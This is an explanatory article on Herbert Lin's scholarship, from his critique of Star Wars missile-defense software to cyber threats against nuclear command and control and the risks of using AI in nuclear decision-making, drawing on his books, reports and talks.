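# Herb Lin on AI, cyber threats and risks to nuclear command and control

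## Herb Lin's career and his doubts about missile-defense software

Herbert Lin is an American scholar of cyber policy and security at Stanford University. He trained as a physicist, and since the mid-1980s he has written about how far a government can rely on computers in deciding whether to fight a nuclear war. He first wrote about the software for President Reagan's proposed missile shield, and later about cyberattacks on nuclear forces, AI in nuclear command, and the effect of bad information on leaders in a crisis.

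### From sensor to launcher

A country's nuclear enterprise is its nuclear weapons and everything that builds, carries, maintains and commands them. The part called nuclear command and control (NC2) is the people, processes and policies by which a state manages the weapons and orders or prevents their use. NC2 runs on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the technical infrastructure of sensors, computers and communication links.

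In the United States the chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Computers turn these signals into tracks and counts, and officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, judge whether an attack is real. If they think it may be, senior commanders confer with the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president hears the options, picks one and confirms their identity with a code. An encrypted order then goes out to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before acting. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take much less.

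That half hour is especially tight under launch on warning, the policy of launching missiles once sensors report an incoming attack, before any enemy weapon has detonated. Its appeal is that missiles leave their silos, which are fixed targets, before an attacker can destroy them. *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine that campaigned against the policy, listed it among three basic ways to protect land-based missiles. Another was shooting down the incoming warheads. The danger is a false alarm. Borning (1987), a computer scientist who studied such failures, described one from June 3, 1980. At 1:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff telephoned NORAD, whose own sensors had detected nothing, and engineers eventually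 traced the fault to a failed computer chip.

The computers of 1980 followed instructions that programmers had written. Much newer software is made by machine learning, in which a computer is programmed by having it find patterns in data. To build a launch detector this way, engineers would collect recordings of launches and of things that resemble launches, then adjust the program until it told them apart. Lin started with a problem that applies to both kinds of software: someone has to find out beforehand how it will behave in conditions unlike any before.

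### From MIT to Stanford

Lin earned his doctorate in physics at MIT, whose Center for International Studies published his early work on missile defense. From 1986 to 1990 he handled defense policy and arms control on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. He then spent more than two decades at the National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that assembles expert committees to advise the government, and became chief scientist of its computing board. Since then he has written and taught at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and Hoover Institution. He also sits on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock.

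Committees write the Council's reports, so the reports are better evidence of how Lin works than of his personal opinions. The best known is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which he edited with the lawyer Kenneth Dam. Police and intelligence agencies wanted to limit the spread of strong encryption, and they often hinted that classified information supported their position. Most of the committee's members received the classified briefings and still concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without that information. The committee judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm because, although it sometimes hides criminals and spies, it also protects businesses and citizens from them. It recommended that no law bar the use of encryption inside the United States.

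Lin's later studies also examined what technology can deliver. A 2008 committee on data mining found that automatically identifying terrorists from masses of personal records was not feasible, largely because such a search would flag too many innocent people. The 2007 cybersecurity report emphasized known protections that organizations failed to adopt, and a 2014 cybersecurity primer described security as a contest with no final victory. Another 2014 report gave officials a list of ethical questions to ask about a military technology before they commit to it. In 2016 Lin served on President Obama's Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, which wanted to move the burden of security away from ordinary users. He moved back towards nuclear matters with a 2009 report on cyberattack and his 2021 book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*. A summary of an interview about the book, the Hoover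 Institution's *Herbert Lin On Cyber Threats And Nuclear Weapons*, presents the book's central dilemma as a choice between systems with many capabilities and simpler ones that are easier to secure, a version of the choice Lin had encountered in 1985.

### The case against the software

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Planners imagined satellites and ground stations that would attack Soviet missiles in layers, first in the few minutes while their engines burned, then during the 20 to 30 minutes they coasted through space, and finally in the last seconds above their targets. "Battle management" software would connect the sensors and weapons.

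Lin circulated a draft on that software in February 1985, titled "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?" (BMD is ballistic missile defense). The version that replaced it later that year was titled *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985). The argument reached a wide public on December 1, 1985, when Scientific American published Lin's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985). The summary under the headline said only that developing reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

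Lin's first premise is that the software would have to be very large. The computers would have to follow thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys within half an hour. The Fletcher report, an official 1983 study, estimated the program at 6 to 10 million instructions, according to McCarthy (1985), a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of AI research, who thought the critics were wrong. The Fletcher panel expected the software to be harder to build than any yet produced. Taken alone, this is the weakest of Lin's premises. Defenders of SDI pointed to the telephone network, which was arguably more complicated and worked, though its engineers had decades of daily traffic in which to find their mistakes.

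The second premise is that nobody could write down what the program should do. Programmers work from a specification, which states the correct response to each situation, but in missile defense the situations depend on an opponent who wants the specification to be wrong. The physicist Richard Garwin gave a good example at a debate at Stanford on December 19, 1985. He suggested that the Soviets could make warheads look like decoys, whereas most people worried about the reverse. The Soviets could also fire old boosters as decoys and put a few real warheads on some of them, so that the defense could not ignore any of the boosters. An attendee reported his remarks in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an e-mail newsletter that Lin was moderating by the following year.

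Missile-defense software is also hard to test under realistic conditions. Engineers can test a radar or an interceptor, but nobody can stage a nuclear attack by thousands of missiles to see whether the parts work together. Lin cited the Pentagon's worldwide command network as a precedent. It passed messages adequately in routine use, but its performance fell badly when an exercise connected additional regional centers to it. Errors of this kind arise from coincidences of timing and load, so they are hard to reproduce and therefore hard to find. Repairs are also risky, because a programmer who removes one error quite often introduces another.

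Finally, the system would have to work the first time. Ordinary software becomes reliable because users find faults and developers fix them over many releases. A missile defense would be used in a single battle, too short for anyone to diagnose and fix a failure.

These premises imply that a government could not have good grounds for trusting the system, but not that the system would fail. Lin's case is stronger because he claims only that trust would be unjustified. David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned on June 28, 1985 from the panel advising the Pentagon on SDI computing, went further. In a series of essays, Parnas (1985) explained why the properties of the proposed software made it unattainable, and why he expected neither better programming methods nor AI to help.

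McCarthy answered that the software could be tested in great numbers of simulated battles. He also hoped that programs could be mathematically proved correct. Both methods catch real errors, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and a simulation includes only the enemy actions its designers thought of, so neither refutes Lin's second premise. McCarthy's better point was that a defense need not be perfect to deter.

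### The Eastport reply

The panel that Parnas left was the Eastport Study Group, led by the computer scientist Danny Cohen. It met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. Its report appeared in December, the same month as Lin's article, so it was a reply to the critics' general case rather than to his article. *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was within reach of technology that "could be developed within the next several years".

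The panel attached a large condition. The contractors who briefed it had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory that made up less than five percent of the total cost. The panel thought this was backwards. It believed there were fairly inflexible limits on how complex and reliable software could become, and warned that reliable software might be unobtainable "at any cost" under the contractors' approach. The panel and Lin held similar views of the designs the Pentagon was then considering.

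The Fletcher report had described, as an ideal, a central file tracking every object in the sky and shared by every part of the system. The Eastport panel instead proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that could act largely on their own, keeping central control only for command authority and the overall picture of the battle. The panel had found that tight coordination, such as preventing two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 percent while creating many of the difficulties in reliability and testing. If the groups hardly depend on one another, each needs simpler software, and one group's failure does not bring down the rest.

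A defense made of nearly independent parts would also ease the testing problem. "Short of a war," the panel acknowledged, "there can never be a full-scale test". It added that the same is true of America's nuclear missiles, which nobody has fired all at once. Planners trust those missiles because they do not interact. If a missile has hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about four-fifths of such missiles to hit in a war. With nearly independent parts, they could likewise use tests of each part to estimate how the whole defense would perform.

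This is a serious answer to Lin's third premise, because it shows that the lack of a full-scale test is not fatal in itself. But the answer depends on the parts failing independently. Missiles mostly fail because of defects in individual pieces of hardware, whereas copies of a program share every mistake in it and will make the same mistake at the same moment when the enemy does something unforeseen. Lin had raised this point in an online exchange in September 1985, when he objected that a correspondent's table of reliability estimates for the system assumed independent failures.

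At the Stanford debate, Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist and Eastport member, proposed a remedy in which autonomous platforms would run software from different vendors and coordinate, if at all, only through advice. Parnas replied that the platforms would still form one system, whatever it was called, and that the task was hard enough to need all the information they could share. Soon afterward, in January 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment relevant to the use of different vendors. Twenty-seven programmers or teams each wrote a program to the same specification for a simplified missile-interception problem. In a million trial runs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and an error in the specification affects all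 their programs.

The 20 percent difference could mean that many more warheads get through. The panel did not define its measure of performance, but suppose the figure means that a tightly coordinated defense destroys a fifth more warheads than a loose one. At the debate, the moderator put the Soviet arsenal at about 9,000 strategic warheads. If the tightly coordinated defense destroyed 90 percent of them, the loose one would destroy 75 percent, and the number getting through would rise from 900 to 2,250. That difference may be tolerable to a military planner who wants the Soviets to doubt that a first strike would work, but it is not slight for the people in the cities.

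The dispute over software was therefore partly about the purpose of missile defense. Lin complained in a letter to the journal Science that the report treated deterrence as the primary goal, and Parnas, in *Star Wars Software* (1986), also wrote to the journal. Cohen and Seitz, in their response to *Star Wars Software* (1986), answered for the panel, the Eastport Study Group, that the word "deterrence” appeared only three times in the report and that national policy had been outside their remit. The word count does not settle Lin's complaint, because the panel judged feasibility with a modest purpose in mind. It had written that it did not expect early deployments to provide a near-perfect defense, and that their value would lie largely in making a Soviet attack more uncertain.

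The Eastport reply largely succeeds if the goal is a partial defense that complicates an attack. It does not succeed for the shield Reagan had described, because it does not address the unknown specification or the fact that the system would have only one chance to work, and it relies on an independence that nobody had demonstrated. Congress asked its own technical advisers to examine the question, and their conclusion was closer to Lin's. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found a significant probability that a software failure would be catastrophic in the system's first real battle. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported the program, rejected that finding in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*. The United States never built the system, so the dispute was never resolved by deployment or battle.

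### The treaty book

If engineers cannot establish what a weapon's software will do, foreign inspectors are even less able to. This problem is relevant to Lin's next subject, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their national territories against strategic missiles. The treaty's drafters had interceptor rockets and radars in mind. By the mid-1980s both countries were studying lasers and other devices that did not fit the text well, and in October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading under which it could develop and test such devices but not deploy them.

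Lin's 95-page book *New Weapon Technologies & the ABM Treaty* (1988), published in cooperation with MIT's Center for International Studies, was part of this dispute. In these years he looked for limits on physical quantities that each side could observe from a distance. The speed and height of the target in a weapons test are good candidates, because long-range missiles fly faster and higher than most targets that may lawfully be used to test air-defense missiles. An interceptor's software may determine whether it can hit a strategic warhead at all, but it is hard to limit this way because satellites cannot see it and a government could replace it the day after an inspection.

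The Soviet Union showed some interest in technical limits of this general kind. In April 1987 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suggested that Soviet and American experts draw up a list of devices to keep out of space, according to a contemporary account by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, also expressed interest publicly. But the administration kept to its broad reading, and a joint working group set up in Geneva that January had produced nothing.

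## How cyberattacks could cause or prevent the use of nuclear weapons

The United States never built Reagan's missile shield, but its nuclear forces came to depend on software anyway. Computers now help scientists judge whether aging warheads still work, guide missiles and bombers, and warn the president of a possible attack. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2021) examined what could happen if an opponent interfered with those computers. In the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2022 Books of Note* (2022), Shannon Bugos quoted the book's motivating question: how could growing dependence on information technology "lead to a nuclear war that no sane person would want?"

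### Blocked launches and mistaken escalation

Offensive cyber operations enter an adversary's computer systems to spy on, degrade or destroy them or their data. In slides for a talk in December 2021, Lin divided the nuclear risks from such operations into two types. The first is a blocked launch, in which an adversary prevents the United States from using nuclear weapons after the president has properly ordered it, for instance in retaliation. The second is mistaken escalation, in which American officials might conclude that an adversary is after their nuclear weapons when it is only spying or attacking conventional forces. Scholars call this inadvertent escalation, because the conflict grows worse when one side reads the other's deliberate act as more threatening than intended. Lin adds that a provocateur, such as a terrorist group, may disguise its cyberattack as another country's in the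 hope of starting a war.

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the president orders their use, and never to be usable otherwise. An attacker could keep the weapons from being used as ordered by cutting communications with the launch crews, altering an order, or tricking the crews into doubting a genuine one. To cause an unauthorized launch, an insider could impersonate the president, or an intruder could send launch centers a signal that seems to come from an airborne command post.

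Measures to keep a cyberattack from blocking a launch can make mistaken escalation more likely. Planners who fear being cut off from their missiles can plan to launch earlier, on warning, but this leaves less time to discover that the warning is false. Adding communication links gives attackers more places to insert a false order, and searching networks harder for intruders turns up more intrusions that officials could misread in a crisis. Extra identity checks have the opposite drawback, because they can prevent a launch if the crew doesn't complete them in time.

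In a longer set of slides from the same month, Lin observed that officers tend to emphasize "always" and civilians "never", which gives military operators a reason to bypass security. As an example, he said the codes for unlocking Minuteman missiles in the mid-1970s were all zeros. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

### How an attacker gets in

An attacker first needs an access path, which is a route to the computer such as a network connection, a supplier's software update or a careless employee. The attacker also needs a vulnerability, which is a weakness to exploit. The payload is the code that may then copy secret data, alter data that people rely on, or make the system unusable.

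*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (Lin, 2021), an article drawn from the book, gives examples of cyber risks outside the command system. The United States no longer tests nuclear explosives, so scientists rely on simulations to judge the stockpile. Someone who subtly altered the programs or databases could corrupt those judgments. A small change to an aircraft's software could make a stealth bomber more visible to radar. Disconnecting a system from the internet helps, but its components still come from many suppliers, and people still carry data to and from it.

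The best evidence that such flaws are common is a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, on tests of weapons then under development. One team of testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to control it fully. Another made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Operators sometimes detected the testers but did nothing, and program officials dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. These findings concern weapons in general and do not show that anyone could do the same to NC3.

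Lin expects the danger to grow because commanders keep wanting more functions from their systems. Each new function needs more code and more connections, which create more places for mistakes. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components, since ten components form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Designers have to check every interaction because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Lin's old point that nobody can fully test complex software matters more here, since an opponent is searching for the errors. He quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who warned of designs "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies".

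Lin acknowledges exceptions to the rule. Better programming tools can make software simpler without reducing what it does, at least for a while. Some complexity is also worth adding, such as the sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery. But he complains that users rarely give up a function for the sake of security, because security does nothing for them until someone attacks.

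### Spying that looks like preparation for a first strike

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or sensors for both nuclear and conventional forces. It saves money and helps commanders fight. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. In his book, Lin treats misread espionage and misread attacks on shared systems as separate scenarios, but a real crisis could easily combine them.

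Suppose American and Chinese forces are fighting a limited conventional war. Beijing fears that Washington will turn to nuclear weapons, so it sends hackers into American NC3 to look for signs of preparation. American defenders find the intrusion. They may learn how the hackers got in, but spies and saboteurs use the same routes and flaws, and the defenders cannot know what the payload will do until it runs. Lin said in a talk for a US Strategic Command series that the purpose can be hard to determine even after it runs (summarized in NSI's *Cyber Risks in Nuclear Escalation Scenarios*, 2021).

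Meanwhile, other Chinese hackers attack a communications satellite to disrupt American conventional operations, but the satellite also carries nuclear orders. Officials in Washington now see an intruder in the command network and a failing link to their nuclear forces, which is roughly what they would expect before a first strike. They might put bombers in the air or prepare to launch missiles on warning. The hackers in the command network were looking for such preparations and would report them to Beijing.

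American policy makes this more dangerous. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration's statement of nuclear strategy, left open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on command or warning systems. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham studied the risk in a US-Chinese crisis and also concluded, in 2020, that it could not be dismissed.

The steps up to the alert are plausible, but the step from alert to launch is much less certain. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president who suspects sabotage can wait, as long as orders can still reach the submarines. A country with fewer weapons and no secure submarines would have more reason to fire early. The scenario may therefore be more dangerous if the roles are reversed and American spies are in the other country's network.

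### Malware announced in a crisis

Cyber weapons are hard to use as threats. A government can parade its missiles, but if it reveals how it can enter an opponent's systems, the opponent will block its access. Keeping the secret is also dangerous. Lin, drawing on the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, describes a country that has secretly compromised its opponent's nuclear forces and so sees no need to back down. The opponent, unaware that it is weaker, sees no need to back down either.

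In another of Lin's scenarios, the attacker reveals part of its secret. Country A has worked through country B's suppliers to plant malware in some of B's nuclear delivery systems. As a crisis worsens, A tells B what it has done, provides clues that lead B's engineers to a few examples, and then says that there are many more.

B now has proof that A can do this, but doesn't know how often A has done it. Suppose B has twelve missile submarines, and A reveals malware in two and claims to have infected eight in all. B may be able to rely on ten submarines or only four. If engineers search another submarine and find nothing, they may still have missed something, and each search takes a submarine out of service when B most needs it.

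A presumably hopes that B will back down, but B might instead decide that A is bluffing, or use the weapons it still trusts before A can disable them too. Lin leaves B's choice open. A, too, faces uncertainty because it cannot be sure that its remaining malware still works, and B knows that A has a reason to exaggerate.

### Lin's earlier work on cyberattack

Several of the book's premises come from Lin's earlier work on offensive operations. In the National Research Council's 2009 report on cyberattack, which Lin edited with William Owens and Kenneth Dam, the committee stressed that cyber spying and cyberattack differ mainly in the payload. It also found that the United States had no settled policy for using cyberweapons and had hardly debated them in public. In a 2012 article on escalation, Lin considered how states could signal restraint or verify a cease-fire when neither can see what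 the other's hackers are doing. In another article that year, he examined how the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, apply to networks that soldiers and civilians share.

Lin's 2016 paper on attribution distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person who launched it and the government or group responsible. Establishing responsibility can take weeks or months of intelligence work, too long for a president who has half an hour to decide. Lin also wrote that year about governing cyber weapons. Rules about their use are easier to imagine than a ban on possession, because inspectors would face the same problem as with interceptor software under the ABM Treaty, and cyber weapons are made with ordinary civilian skills and machines.

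*Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), which Lin edited with the political scientist Amy Zegart, includes the chapter by Gartzke and Lindsay on the dangers of secrecy. In another chapter, Lin and Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, criticized US Cyber Command's 2018 "vision" of continually confronting adversaries in cyberspace. They doubted that the command had thought enough about how adversaries would respond. The nuclear scenarios give another reason for doubt, because the more often American teams enter foreign networks, the more chances they have to cause the misreading Lin fears.

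### The test in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested some of these expectations. Lin said on a podcast that April that "everybody including me" had expected cyberattacks that had not come, according to Forcepoint, the security company that produces the podcast. CISAC's *Experts puzzled as to why Russia has not launched major cyber attack* lists Lin's possible explanations: American help had strengthened Ukraine's defenses, American hackers had disrupted Russian attacks, or Russia was not capable of a major attack. In a June 2023 episode of the Hoover Institution's *Matters of Policy & Politics*, Lin said that the limited results were "not for lack of trying".

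Later assessments favor the explanations based on good defense and limited Russian ability. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) credits Ukrainian and NATO defenses and describes serious Russian failures to coordinate cyberattacks with fighting on the ground. Jon Bateman, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, found that Russia's cyber operations had little military effect. In a comparison of three recent conflicts published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, cyberattacks achieved no more than tactical disruption. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2023) cautions against generalizing, since outsiders know little about what either side expected its hackers to achieve.

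This counts against Lin's claim, in his December 2021 slides, that offense dominates defense in most situations before a war and in many during one. The prewar part is better supported. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of wind turbines in Germany, a small example of how damage to a shared system can spread beyond the intended target.

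The evidence from Ukraine therefore weakens the argument that a cyberattack could block a nuclear launch, since such an attack would have to work. It does much less to weaken the argument that an intrusion could cause escalation by mistake, because the other side only has to discover it, and a country with excellent defenses may discover more intrusions.

### What Lin recommends

Lin focuses mostly on the design of American systems, partly because he does not expect threats to deter attackers. He told the Hoover Institution that "nobody knows" how to deter cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems.

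Lin's central recommendation is to ask less of the technology. Officials should define the minimum that NC3 must do and build a fairly simple system that does it, adding other functions only afterward. That minimum might exclude, for example, the ability to send new targets to bombers in flight. The minimum could be the basis of an independent backup.

Lin would also run the old and new systems side by side for an extended period and compare their outputs, because engineers have spent decades correcting the old one. He concedes that this would be expensive. The comparison also could not cover the new functions, which Lin expects to bring much of the added risk, because the old system does not perform them.

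Other recommendations concern organizations and habits. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, should have its own money to buy NC3, because the armed services tend to put their conventional needs first. War planners should have to write down how an adversary might mistake an attack on its conventional forces for one on its nuclear forces. The United States should keep reliable channels open to its adversaries. Operators should work as though an intruder were already in the network, and should be able to do essential tasks, such as planning the refueling of bombers, without the computer. Testers should be free to attack as a real enemy would. Lin once watched an Army exercise in which the opposing force was supposedly free to innovate, but its members told him they were highly constrained in cyberattacks.

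The most contentious proposal is to give up launch on warning, and perhaps the land-based missiles that make it attractive. Lin accepts that this would weaken deterrence somewhat, but leaders would have time to find out whether a warning came from a fault or a hacker. He argues that the less likely a real attack on the missiles becomes, the more the risk of a cyber failure matters by comparison. This argument is sound but incomplete, because the two probabilities are not independent. If giving up launch on warning made an attack more likely, some of the benefit would disappear, and Lin does not estimate how much.

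Anna Miskelley, a graduate student who reviewed the book in American University's *Book Review*, praised its treatment of such trade-offs but thought its more radical proposals were politically infeasible. She also reported that critics think the choice over launch on warning is harder than Lin conveys. They consider an accidental launch very unlikely, and point out that none of 32 American nuclear weapons accidents led to a nuclear detonation or a war. But most of those accidents involved aircraft that crashed or lost their bombs, so they are weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a false warning. Miskelley makes a better criticism when she says Lin underplays how much a system's functionality depends on its security, since a compromised system may not work at all.

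Other published reactions were mostly favorable. The publisher quotes recommendations from CHOICE, a magazine for academic librarians, and the scholarly review site H-War, though publishers tend to quote favorable passages. The publisher also calls the book the first to consider cyber risks across the entire nuclear enterprise. That claim is best read narrowly, because Andrew Futter had published *Hacking the Bomb* in 2018. Jeffrey Caton reviewed the two books together for the US Army War College's journal.

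### Old wires and new networks

Lin largely agrees with the objection that the present system is already well protected because it is old and isolated. He cites senior commanders who called the cyber threat to today's NC3 "fairly minimal", and he attributes this to the way engineers have connected newer components, using dedicated point-to-point lines that are largely separate from other networks. Lindsay, in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated".

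Isolation does not prevent every failure. In 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for an hour. No hacker was involved, but Lin uses the incident to show what one might achieve. Isolation is still a good reason to doubt that hackers could easily launch American missiles today, but it does not answer Lin's main warning about replacing dedicated lines with a network that uses internet protocols and connects more closely to conventional forces. Experts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, gave a similar warning, and NTI reports that they supported a government "fail-safe review" to look for such weaknesses.

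The military has still not finished replacing its old nuclear command equipment in 2026. It chose contractors in 2024 for new airborne command posts and for the aircraft that relay orders to submarines, but neither fleet has entered service. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that modernizing command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2019 that the old equipment might not function adequately in about a decade, so the military cannot simply keep it. AI-assisted hacking strengthens Lin's case for simplicity because it lets attackers find and exploit software flaws faster and more cheaply. They still need a way into an isolated network, however.

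## Where AI could be used in nuclear command and control, and where it should not

Engineers replacing the old command equipment also have to decide how much AI to put in it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article for the Texas National Security Review, Lin wrote that nobody objects to AI autocomplete in a word processor at a nuclear headquarters, while giving ChatGPT the launch codes would be absurd. Most real proposals fall between these extremes, such as using AI to predict which missile parts will fail, plan a cruise missile's route, combine signals from many sensors, or suggest courses of action to commanders in a war.

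Lin offers five principles for judging these proposals:

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control.
2. The risks of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine, command arrangements and priorities.
3. Countries are unlikely to agree on limits to nuclear uses of AI, because they could not verify them.
4. A country can still reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
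5. In some places AI can strengthen human control over the weapons.

### What the person in the loop knows

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France have also promised human control, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise to keep a human in the loop means that a person will take part in a decision, but it doesn't specify how much that person will know or control.

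Lin imagines a chain of command in which only the last step involves a person. Programs collect signals from satellites and radars, classify them as signs of an attack under way, and send the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader makes the decision but knows only what the programs have supplied, and could not easily check how they reached the recommendation. A machine-learning system stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot translate into rules they can follow. Leaders are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a computer's conclusions.

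Lin therefore prefers meaningful human control, a stricter standard: the person must be able to understand, question and refuse the machine's recommendations. He concedes that neither this term nor the Pentagon's similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has a firm definition. In his imagined chain, the leader can refuse the recommendation but has no independent information to question it with. An officer who reads the radar data separately would help, as would more time.

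Lin is right that keeping a human "in the loop" guarantees little by itself. He is less fair to the American pledge, which covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as the decision itself. Taken literally, the pledge would forbid the wholly automated chain he describes, though the British and Chinese wording might not. The stricter standard is also hard to meet even when no AI is involved, because a president with a few minutes to decide whether to launch on warning may be unable to question much.

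Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, worries about AI influencing the leader indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many ordinary intelligence and conventional systems feed into them. An analyst's chatbot could influence an assessment that later shapes a nuclear option without anyone telling the president. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such assessments, a modest rule that would give the person in the loop something specific to ask about.

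The Pentagon's phrase comes from its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered that directive to be updated within 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

### Proposals to let a machine launch

At least one detailed and serious proposal exists for entrusting the launch decision to a computer, although Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged". *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that fast and stealthy missiles might leave a president with six minutes at most. The president would therefore approve a set of responses in advance, and an AI system would detect the attack, choose among the responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin hedged, writing that the United States "may need" such a system and that their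 main concern was the shrinking time. A reply in War on the Rocks, which had also published the proposal, called the idea "a recipe for disaster".

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, who still made the final decision.

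Another motive for automation is to make threats believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this on 800 British adults. They read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its forces there. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would.

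The group that read about the computer put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. It also had a larger share who strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, 20 percent compared with 10.9 percent. Two more experiments, one on about 1,060 members of the public and one on 117 members of Parliament, used softer wording. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence from all three experiments as somewhat inconsistent.

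The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might not know. In a real crisis, Russia would have to persuade NATO that its software would do what Putin said. The temptation is still worth taking seriously, since Russia has not pledged to keep humans in control. A later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), noted that Perimeter was meant for retaliation, whereas a new system could help a country keep territory it had seized.

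Lin's remark is therefore too strong, but he is right that the idea of machines launching nuclear weapons poorly reflects what the Pentagon is doing. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority there, although work continues on some, such as the cybersecurity of NC3.

### Six criteria and a score

Lin gives six conditions that make the more ordinary proposed uses of AI less risky. A use is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if businesses are doing something similar that the military can learn from, and if people have enough time to review the output and can check it against the facts. It also helps if the rest of the system still works with the AI switched off, and if some independent mechanism can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predicting when parts will wear out does well on all six.

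Lin (2025) applied these criteria to the five functions of nuclear command and control in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a November 2025 talk to Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Force management maintains the weapons and keeps them under control, and planning prepares options for their use. Situation monitoring follows what adversaries and one's own forces are doing. Decision-making covers the consultation about whether to use the weapons, and force direction turns the decision into authenticated orders.

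| Criterion | Force management | Planning | Situation monitoring | Force direction | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Commercial equivalent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but |
| Time for human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checkable against facts | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | No |
| AI can be separated | Yes | Sometimes | Depends | No | No |
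| Failure can be mitigated | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Lin's score | 6 | 5 | About 4 | 2 | 1 |

Lin calls this a "strawman assessment", meaning a draft for others to attack, and says the checklist should start a discussion. The scoring is the easiest part to attack. Lin calls the criteria incommensurate, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale, but he also says an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. In the table, he goes further and adds them up. The totals are consistent with counting "sometimes" and "depends" as half a point and "usually" and "yes, but" as a full point. Adding gives every criterion equal weight, so having a commercial equivalent would make up for having no way to stop a mistaken launch order.

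Even without weighting the criteria, one function is clearly less risky than another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. By this test, force management is the least risky function and decision-making the most, but the three functions in between have no clear order. For example, planning has lower stakes than situation monitoring, but its results are harder to check. The scores for these three functions therefore depend on weights that Lin doesn't defend.

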